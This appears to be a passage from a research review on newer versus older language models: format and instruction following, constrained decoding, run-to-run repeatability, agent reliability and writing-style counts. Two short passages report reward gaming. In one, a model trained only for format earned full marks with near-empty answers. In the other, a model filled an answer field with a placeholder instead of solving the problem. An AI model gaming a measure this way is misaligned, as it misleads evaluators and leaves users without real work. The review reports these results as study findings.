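| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2% → 83.3% | 71.2% → 71.1% |

The large drops in 2025 therefore came mostly from small or older models. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether downloadable reasoning models follow instructions about the language, format or length of the chain of thought itself. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25 percent of its chains of thought, and compliance fell further on harder tasks.

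### Successive versions in 2026

The best models now follow most instructions on IFBench, the set of 300 prompts that Xu and Wu used. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, Grok 4.3 ranks first with 83.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9 percent each. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) measured 27.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

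The results for single updates look less encouraging. Goldstein and colleagues asked 17 models to draft documents following a list of instructions, such as "write this section in German" or "use the word 'tournament' at least three times". In some tasks, each instruction applied to one section of an outline, while in others there was no outline and every instruction applied to the whole document. The scores below are the average share of instructions obeyed over eight runs per task, with a small weight for reproducing the outline.

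| Update | With outline | Without outline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.71 → 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Opus 5 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.72 → 0.65 |
| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano → GPT-5.4 nano | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.58 |

All four newer versions did worse without an outline. The GLM result is the most informative because both versions share the same pretrained model, so the 18-point drop must come from later training. The GPT-5.6 Sol result agrees with Xu and Wu, who found that the same update lowered the strict score on IFBench.

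Some of the instructions behind these scores concern content rather than format, and a language model judged whether the drafts met them. Its judgments were lenient. In a check against human ratings, it accepted 45 of the 78 passages that people had rejected. Goldstein and colleagues also did not check each task for contradictory instructions, which are more likely when every instruction applies to the whole text.

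Another result from the same test favors stronger models. When Goldstein and colleagues added instructions elsewhere in a document, the score for an unchanged section fell by 5.5 percent per step for GPT-5 nano, 1.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.4 percent for Kimi K3. On short documents with the most instructions, GPT-5 nano scored 0.47 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.93. Format-following is thus much better in far more capable models, even though it can get worse from one strong version to the next.

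Whether stronger models are better or worse at following JSON formats depends on the model family and the source material. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON records from encyclopedia passages, meeting transcripts and text from scanned documents. A record counted as valid if it was readable JSON with the required fields and types. The researchers work for JigsawStack, which also entered a model of its own.

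| Valid records | Passages (5,000) | Scanned documents (209) | Meetings (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 | 97.4 → 98.8 → 99.9% | 86.7 → 93.2 → 92.0% | 93.0 → 91.3 → 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3 Flash Preview | 98.3 → 95.1% | 78.6 → 76.4% | 86.0 → 77.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 97.5 → 94.5% | 88.0 → 99.5% | 88.6 → 77.3% |

The GPT models improved on passages until almost no records were invalid, but they got worse on meetings. Gemma 4 did worse than Gemma 3 on two kinds of source and much better on the third. Singh and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could, so these differences do not test whether reasoning disturbs the format.

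A model can also score well on format while giving poor answers. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for following format instructions. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0 percent, but its median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5, and some answers with full marks contained little except the required words. When the reward also covered content, the answers stayed long and the score on Goldstein's own test rose from 0.42 to 0.82. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve or weaken format-following, depending on what the reward measures.

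### Constrained decoding

Customers who need valid records do not have to rely on the model's obedience. Constrained decoding, which probably explains why strict mode removed Ronacher's invented fields, enforces the format while the model writes:

1. Software converts the required format, usually a JSON schema that lists the permitted fields and types, into a finite-state machine. This is a map of what may come next at each point in the record. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how a tool called Outlines does this.
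2. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the others by their total, Z, so that they add up to one again.
4. The software picks a token, moves to the next point on the map and repeats the process until the record is complete.

Suppose a model has written the field name "monthly_rent" and the schema requires a whole number. The model assigns a probability of 50 percent to the word "twelve", 30 percent to 1200 and 20 percent to 1250, each treated here as one token. The software rules out the word, so Z is 0.5 and the probabilities of the two numbers become 60 and 40 percent. The record will now certainly contain a number. But if the rent in the lease is $1,200, the number still has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, because the schema also permits 1250.

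Records in a valid format often have wrong contents. On the encyclopedia passages, 99.9 percent of GPT-5.4's records were valid, but only 82.5 percent of the values matched the reference and 48.6 percent of the records were entirely correct. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American", but other errors were real. For one meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35, a model entered "25 to 35", which a format check would not catch.

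In practice, enforcing a schema does not guarantee even valid output. When Singh and colleagues switched on the providers' own enforcement for the meeting transcripts, the share of valid records rose from 86.0 to 95.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent for GPT-5.4. The test's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may be part of the reason, because a record that stops halfway is invalid even if every token in it was allowed. Providers also support only part of the JSON Schema standard and reject some schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested three providers on a 369-field schema for company filings, and none returned a valid record, with or without enforcement.

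### Whether a required format lowers accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in a required format. It found that strict formats could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks and raise it on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed set of labels. Accuracy hardly changed when a model answered freely and then converted its answer to the required format.

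The company dottxt replied that year that the free and constrained conditions had not been comparable (recounted in Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, *Constrained Decoding*, 2026). A later causal analysis found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios (reviewed in *Capacity, Not Format*, 2026).

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured separately how much accuracy models lose when a prompt asks for a format and when software also enforces it. Six downloadable models answered 61.5 percent of questions correctly when they wrote freely, 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7 percent when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Answering freely and then converting the answer to the format significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model reason before it wrote the formatted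 answer helped in 43 and hurt in 11. Reasoning had made models worse at following formats in 2025, but here it recovered much of the accuracy lost to formatting.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that enforcement cannot hurt if everything else stays the same. Each time the software removes forbidden tokens, it divides the probability of the remaining ones by Z. Over an answer of T tokens, the probability of the correct answer becomes

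P(correct, enforced) = P(correct, free) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Z is never larger than 1, so the probability stays the same or rises. In the lease example, it rises from 30 to 60 percent. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and that the model has already finished its reasoning, which must be the same in both cases. It does not cover a format that also constrains the reasoning.

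Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement matched or beat free output when the prompt and the expected format were the same. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 89.6 to 91.6 percent on a puzzle about the last letters of names. Lee and colleagues found a small loss, and the scoring may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues counted a right answer as wrong if the program could not extract it, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from malformed records. Enforcement can help more under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, which is closer to the situation of a customer whose software needs a valid record.

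Some models are exceptions. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that enforcement raised one weak model's accuracy from zero to 75 percent but lowered the accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a much larger model, from 92.5 to 35.0 percent.

Lee and colleagues also found that most of the newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when a prompt asked for a format. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on average, while GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5. But when software enforced XML, another notation for structured data, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5 percent on the same mathematics prompts where GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent. The newer model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. This did not happen with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on enforced JSON and that the skill did not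 carry over to other formats.

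## Repeated runs: whether more capable models are more predictable

Goldstein and colleagues averaged eight runs of each task in their test of drafting instructions. A customer can't tell from such an average whether a model handles the same tasks every time or occasionally fails on any of them. The difference matters for predictability, which can mean either repeatability or foreseeable errors. Errors are foreseeable when they fall where a user expects them, for example on tasks that look difficult or on answers about which the model reports low confidence.

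Suppose model A is always right on 80 percent of tasks and always wrong on the rest, while model B is right 95 percent of the time on every task. B has the better average, but if a customer runs every task eight times, A succeeds in all eight runs on 80 percent of the tasks and B on only 66 percent (0.95⁸). B is still better for a customer who runs each task once and can tolerate some errors. A suits a customer who can find out in advance which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

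Pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the share on which at least one does. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar codebases, shows that the two measures can rank models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6 percent of its runs and at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 23.4 percent and 36 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most of any model's, but its overall score was the most stable because gains on some tasks canceled out losses on others.

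A handful of runs may not reveal that a model's results are inconsistent. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 made ten attempts at one task with several kinds of injected fault. Its first four runs were perfect and the fifth scored zero. Of the other five, two were perfect and three scored 0.81.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Even at temperature zero, when the software makes no random choices, identical requests can produce different text. One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. It comes to 101 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. A computer that repeats exactly the same calculation also repeats the same rounding,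 so rounding alone can't explain the different text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts the rest of the explanation, which Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave in 2025. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A customer's answer can therefore depend on which other requests arrive at the same time.

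These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. This is more likely in longer answers. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, an answer of 500 tokens would have a 5 percent chance of differing from an earlier run, and a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would have a 63 percent chance.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this noise and found it similar across models. The noise hardly affected token probabilities near 0 or 1 but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Differences in repeatability between models are therefore more likely to come from how close their token probabilities are to 0 or 1, or from the length of their outputs, than from the noise itself. These differences can be large. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks under the same conditions,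 and results varied on 18 percent of them for GPT-Sol and 46 percent for Claude Sonnet.

Developers can remove the effect of batches with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Some serving systems have begun to adopt it, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that making outputs identical has drawbacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested small models and found that token probabilities fluctuated several times as much with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, as with FP16, which rounds more finely.

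A fault in the serving software can also make a model look erratic. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested the extraction of facts from technical datasheets, a Qwen model kept the same verdict across repeats on only 13 of 25 items because a known problem between the server and the model's reasoning mode made some runs end without an answer. With reasoning switched off, Qwen passed 25, 24 and 24 items in three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 every time.

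### Two years of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how repeatability has changed. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent, using tools over several steps, and attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer.

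Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether successes get higher confidence than failures, and a score that combines the two |
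| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to repeatability. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)².

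A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. With enough runs, model A from the example above would score 1 and model B would score 0.81.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over these two years while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, used an earlier draft of the study and reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general test (GAIA) and one-seventh as fast on the customer service test (τ-bench). Kahn probably swapped the two figures, since the paper finds less progress on GAIA. The draft's formula for outcome consistency was also wrong, giving a task no credit unless all five runs agreed.

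The group, which works at Princeton University, publishes the scores of individual models. Its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* allow a comparison of two versions:

| Score on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Match between confidence and success rate | 0.728 | 0.890 |
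| Higher confidence for successes than for failures | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Accuracy kept when the user rephrases | 0.872 | 1.000 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by only 8, but reliability started closer to its maximum. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains were similar, at 48 percent for accuracy and 42 percent for reliability. For outcome consistency, the share was only 17 percent, but with 26 tasks, a single task going from three successes in five runs to five would produce about that much change. Some of the improvement may also come from reasoning, because the study lists a "medium" setting of GPT-5.2 separately. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

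Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The formula for outcome consistency may also explain part of the result, because an agent that always fails gets the maximum score. In the tracker's figures for both tests combined, the four most accurate agents, which succeed 75 to 80 percent of the time, also have the four highest outcome consistency scores (0.81 to 0.87). The least accurate agent, which succeeds 16.7 percent of the time, ranks next at 0.80. The agents of intermediate accuracy score 0.55 to 0.73.

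Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but most of the recent models are reasoning models, which do not accept that setting. These models ran on their developers' defaults, which normally include random sampling, so part of their inconsistency may come from the settings.

Most models were robust to technical faults when one tool call in five failed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) raised the fault rate to 60 percent and found that agents could usually still complete a task in at least one of three runs, but much less often in all three. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient of the three models compared, the gap between these two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points. Resilience did not follow capability, as Gemini 3.1 Pro started from a higher score than GLM-5-Turbo but lost nearly twice as much.

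In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give two ways their conclusion could be wrong. First, reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but it may still be improving quickly. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years, though they doubt progress will be linear because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. Second, unpredictable errors might stop mattering once they are rare enough. For unsupervised work where mistakes have serious consequences, they think this would require an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, far above what any agent in the study achieved.

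### Whether errors fall where users expect them

In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models had become less reliable as developers made them larger and trained them more heavily to follow instructions. They compared models within the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The later models got more questions right but still made mistakes on easy ones, so users had to check answers to even the simplest questions. Early models had often avoided questions they could not answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers frequently missed.

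The title *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* overstates the findings, since the later models also handled different phrasings of the same question better. How often a model declines to answer depends partly on whether its training rewards guessing, so greater capability may not be why the models declined less often. The study also predates today's reasoning models.

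Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Claude models, give confidence figures that match their average success rate much better than earlier models did. However, a model can be well calibrated without being able to identify its own mistakes. If it reports 70 percent confidence in every answer and is right 70 percent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. On τ-bench, newer models have generally become better at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. GPT-5.5 does so in 72 percent of the possible pairs of one success and one failure, compared with 50 percent by chance. On GAIA, this ability has not noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it has worsened.

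A stronger model can make fewer and more predictable errors in following format instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared each model's ordinary accuracy with the share of instructions it obeyed in all ten variants. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of 96 percent and obeyed all ten variants 88 percent of the time, while the figures for Qwen3-32B were 83.1 and 40 percent. If GPT-5's failures had been scattered at random, it would have obeyed all ten variants only about 66 percent of the time (0.96¹⁰). Its failures must therefore cluster on particular prompts, which a customer can find by testing.

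### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A wrong answer may be one that the model gives every time, or one that it gives only in some runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these by asking each question at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. For each question,

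error = bias² + variance,

and the incoherence of a model over a set of questions is

incoherence = sum of the variances / sum of the errors.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored the model's code on each automatic test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). In the opening example, model A always fails the same tasks, so its incoherence is 0. Model B has an error of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0475, so its incoherence is 95 percent. A much worse model that is right half the time on every task has an error of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its incoherence is 50 percent. If a developer improved that model until it matched B, its incoherence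 would nearly double while its variance fell by four-fifths, so higher incoherence does not mean that a model's results vary more.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions, and they were also more coherent on the easy ones. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance as size increased, so incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias also shrank faster when they trained small models of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger models came closer to the target, but variance made up more of their remaining error.

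Length of reasoning had a clearer effect than model size. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all became more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Models also reason longer about hard questions, so to separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

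Yet instructing the models to reason longer raised their accuracy, and it slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A long chain of thought may therefore be a sign that a run has gone wrong rather than the cause. Customers could treat an unusually long run as a warning.

Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Averaging is of little use once an agent has taken an action that is hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

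### Real trade-offs and slower progress

Neither the two-year trend nor the increase in incoherence on hard questions shows a trade-off between capability and repeatability. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose slightly over the two years. On hard questions, the larger models made fewer errors, and incoherence increased only because the inconsistent part of the error shrank more slowly than the rest.

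A similar caution applies to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which compared ten models on short and long tasks. In the strongest models, results varied at least 2.37 times as much on long tasks as on short ones, a higher ratio than in weaker models. But a strong model has very little variance on short tasks. If its success rate falls from 95 percent on short tasks to 75 percent on long ones, its variance roughly quadruples, from 0.0475 to 0.1875. A weak model whose success rate falls from 50 to 10 percent becomes more consistent because it nearly always fails on long tasks.

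On tasks they can do, the strongest models are often the most repeatable. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) had 19 models carry out 467 long tasks, in which each step depended on earlier ones, five times each. The leading models' scores fell by 1.8 to 3.8 points when a task counted as a success only if all five runs succeeded. GPT-5 mini lost 14.6 points under this rule, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3. This is the clearest sign of a newer version becoming less repeatable, but it concerns one pair of small models, and the larger versions do not have this problem.

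The evidence of a trade-off is stronger for exact wording. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) had several models write the same clinical notes repeatedly. Claude Haiku and the Llama models with one and three billion parameters produced identical text every time. The larger Llama and Claude models were more often correct but varied their wording more. With every model, though, more than 96 percent of the notes kept the same meaning from run to run. The variation would therefore matter mainly to customers who compare texts word for word or feed them to software that requires a fixed phrase.

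## Complaints about newer models' writing, and counts that test them

In 2026, users complain that newer models are worse to read and to work with, even though they score higher on tests. These complaints are broader than a model wording the same clinical note differently each time, which few readers would notice.

### The complaints

Y Combinator, a start-up investor, made the most general complaint in a notice inviting founders to build language models that write better. Fogarty (2026) reproduces the notice in full in *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?* Jared Friedman, who signed it, wrote that models had become worse at writing as they improved at code and mathematics, and that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He called this "a structural issue" because he thinks the reward signals that make a model good at code also flatten its style. The notice contains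 no measurements, and Y Combinator has a commercial interest in the claim, since it hopes to fund companies that would solve the problem.

In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes letting GPT-6 Astra work unsupervised for 35 hours on a modified version of the Python language. The model used about 4 billion tokens and produced nothing he could use. He considers it "incredibly impressive", but it edited files oddly. It often wrote a dense throwaway script that cut the text apart and rejoined it, although it had a tool for making such edits. Ronacher was not used to this from Sol and earlier OpenAI models, and he has since seen it in ordinary programming too. He bases this comparison on his experience of using the models, whereas he had counted how often the fault in Opus 4.8 occurred.

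Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. He collected users' reactions and found most of them negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agreed when he announced the model. He called its capability extraordinary but wrote that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

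In August 2026, ChatGPT users noticed it had started to swear in ordinary answers. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, relaying a Business Insider report, describes one recipe with an expletive in the quantity of green onions and another that suggested "big ass kolaches". The swearing began around the time OpenAI changed the default model for free users from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) calls the new default more capable than the old one.

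The timing suggests that the update caused the swearing, though not necessarily by making the model more capable. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* points out that OpenAI's notes on recent models describe personality changes meant to make ChatGPT "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone. Some users thought ChatGPT was copying the way they spoke, which would also explain why it swore more at some people than at others. One of them told Business Insider that the swearing seemed to taper off after a while. OpenAI declined to comment.

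### What complaints can show

One authentic screenshot can show that an irregularity exists, but even many screenshots can't show how common it is, because people who notice nothing unusual don't post about it. If one conversation in 100,000 contained an expletive and a chatbot held ten million conversations a day, there would be 100 new examples every day. The number of posts can also grow while the model stays the same, because people start looking for a phrase once it has become a joke.

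An OpenAI employee known online as roon attributes the complaints to heavy exposure, which can make old mannerisms grate even if the writing has not become worse. Somebody who reads model-written text all day may come to hate a phrase that seemed harmless a year earlier. Roon works for one of the companies being criticized, but the explanation is plausible, and counts can test it. If exposure alone explained the complaints, newer versions would use much the same mannerisms as older ones, about as often.

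Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, made such a count for Graphite, a search-marketing company. Nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families each wrote 10,000 articles on the same topics as 10,000 articles by people. Druck then looked for "tells", the words, phrases and other patterns that a model uses disproportionately more than the human writers did.

GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45 percent of the tells found in either model's articles appeared in both. Because the totals were close, this means that nearly four in ten of Astra's tells were not tells of Sol. For example, Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol, while Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra. Exposure to Sol's mannerisms can't explain why somebody would dislike Astra's new ones. But the total hardly changed, so this count does not support the view that the newer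 model has many more mannerisms.

The best-known tells have weakened. Across the three families, the average strength of 11 of them, including "delve" and "landscape", fell by 21 to 50 percent. Astra uses the em dash 88 percent less often than people did before ChatGPT existed, but it uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often as people do. A customer who tested Astra only for the familiar tells would conclude that its writing had become very natural.

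Other measures of style give mixed results on whether newer models write better. Claude Opus 5 scored 19 percent higher than Claude Opus 4 on a measure of mannered prose, and about two and a half times the human level, but its overall choice of words was closer to human writing than Opus 4's. GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.2 times the human level for mannered prose, but its choice of words was further from human writing than that of GPT-4.1, a much older model.

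Druck's design is close to what the question requires, since every model wrote about the same topics, but not every pair compares a model with its direct successor. OpenAI also sells a GPT-6 Sol, which, judging by its name, is the closer successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, and several versions of Opus came between 4 and 5. Graphite's articles are also all one kind of text. A tell is only a difference from human writers, and some tells, such as a single "in addition", are not faults.

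Fogarty also cites a count by a company called Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models. The share of answers containing "I'd" rose sharply in the later versions. If Parse also kept the settings the same, the rise reflects a real change in the models' wording, and it fits complaints that chatbots talk about themselves more. The rise is weak evidence of worse writing, because some readers would welcome "I'd start with the lease" as plain advice.

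### Counting constructions that are hard to read

A reader can find "furthermore" tiresome and still understand the sentence. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked instead at constructions that earlier research with human readers had linked to difficulty. They collected text from 14 models in three settings:

- **Chat:** Twelve models held one conversation on each of ten everyday topics, such as renting a home or getting a first dog. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user. Most conversations ran to 12 replies.
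- **Coding:** Nine models looked for bugs in five real software projects and discussed their fixes with a simulated owner. Clark and colleagues analyzed only the text that ended each turn, without the code.
- **Essays:** All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total.

The nine models in the coding sessions were Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, the Luna, Terra and Sol versions of GPT-5.6, and two downloadable models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small: two versions of Llama 3.1 and three of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

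Software analyzed the grammar of each sentence and counted the following features. For unusual verbs and subjects, a second program checked each candidate in the context of its sentence.

| Feature | Example from a model | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no "that" marks where the clause begins |
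| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The verb leads readers to expect a person or an animal |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Long distance between related words | "A cat who can always get up and away is..." | Seven words separate "cat" from its verb |
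| Word pairs that never occur in a large human collection | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Unfamiliar combinations are hard to predict |
| Words that are improbable after the two before them | "idempotent config reinstalls" | The reader can't anticipate what comes next |

Longer sentences have longer distances between related words. To remove this effect, Clark and colleagues computed what each model's average distance would be if its sentences were as long as Wikipedia's.

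The human texts used for comparison were film and television subtitles for chat, StackExchange posts for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students. All nine larger models used more rare word combinations than the human writers, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that usually describe living things. In chat, most of them also put more distance between grammatically linked words and used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

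These human baselines have weaknesses. Film dialogue uses short lines and seldom explains topics such as mortgage rates, so some of the difference in chat may come from the subject matter. For lifeless subjects and rare word combinations, the only human texts for comparison were the students' essays. Clark and colleagues did not score subtitles or StackExchange for lifeless subjects, and they had used both collections to define which word combinations were rare. The students were in grades 6 to 12 and the models were not asked to write like them, so part of the gap may be the difference between a teenager's vocabulary and an adult's.

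### Separating wording from meaning

To control for subject matter, Clark and colleagues compared each model's text with a paraphrase, made by using a translation program to turn every sentence into Japanese and back into English. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording, usually with something more common. "Calendar it", for instance, might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model used it where other wording could have expressed the same content. The topic can't explain the change, because it is the same in both versions.

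A translation program would probably smooth out a human writer's style too, so a feature's decline is not very informative by itself. Comparing the decline across models is more useful, since all their text went through the same program. The larger models' text lost many of its rare word combinations, inanimate subjects and verbs made from nouns, while the Llama models' text changed little. Relative clauses with "that" were instead more common in the paraphrases than in the larger models' original text, which suggests that these models tend to leave out optional words.

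The effects were smaller in the essays than in chat and coding. The distance between related words stayed the same or grew slightly after the round trip, and only two models had significantly different numbers of stacked nouns. Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage a compressed style, while an essay answers a single prompt. If so, a lawyer who requests one memo at a time should see less of this style than a programmer who works with a model all afternoon.

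The three Olmo models show how the style might develop during training. They have the same number of parameters but come from different stages: a base model that has only been pretrained, an instruct model that follows requests, and a reasoning model called Think. The difference between the original text and the paraphrase grew from base to instruct to Think, and for Think it was as large as for the commercial models. So a small model can also write this way, and size does not explain the style.

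This is the best evidence in the study for Friedman's claim that training for reasoning harms style, though it comes from one family of models. The two Llama models, one base and one instruct, showed little effect. Conditions also differed somewhat among the Olmo models. The base model could only write essays, by continuing a document, and Think received a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) because of a technical fault. To test a possible cause directly, Clark and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on length.

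The study includes only one clear pair of successive versions, and the change between them went in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven features in three settings). In eight of them, the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a stricter requirement than the usual significance test. With only ten conversations and five coding sessions per model, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but its direction is fairly consistent. A newer version can therefore write more readably than its predecessor, whatever effect training for reasoning has on average.

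The other comparisons are between unlike models. Luna, Terra and Sol belong to the same generation, as do Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the Llama models differ from all of these in size, developer and training. Clark and colleagues did not test any large commercial model from 2024 or 2025, so their results can't confirm that such models' writing has become harder to read since then. The study also didn't have people read the texts, so the evidence that these constructions are difficult comes from earlier experiments, mostly with sentences by human writers.

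### Swearing in the chain of thought

*Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, counts swearing in 200,353 agent runs by 102 models on 21 benchmarks. A program searched the models' reasoning and messages, but not their commands to tools, for swear words. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the search rules, which exclude innocent matches such as the gene name "FucK" and the programming language "brainfuck".

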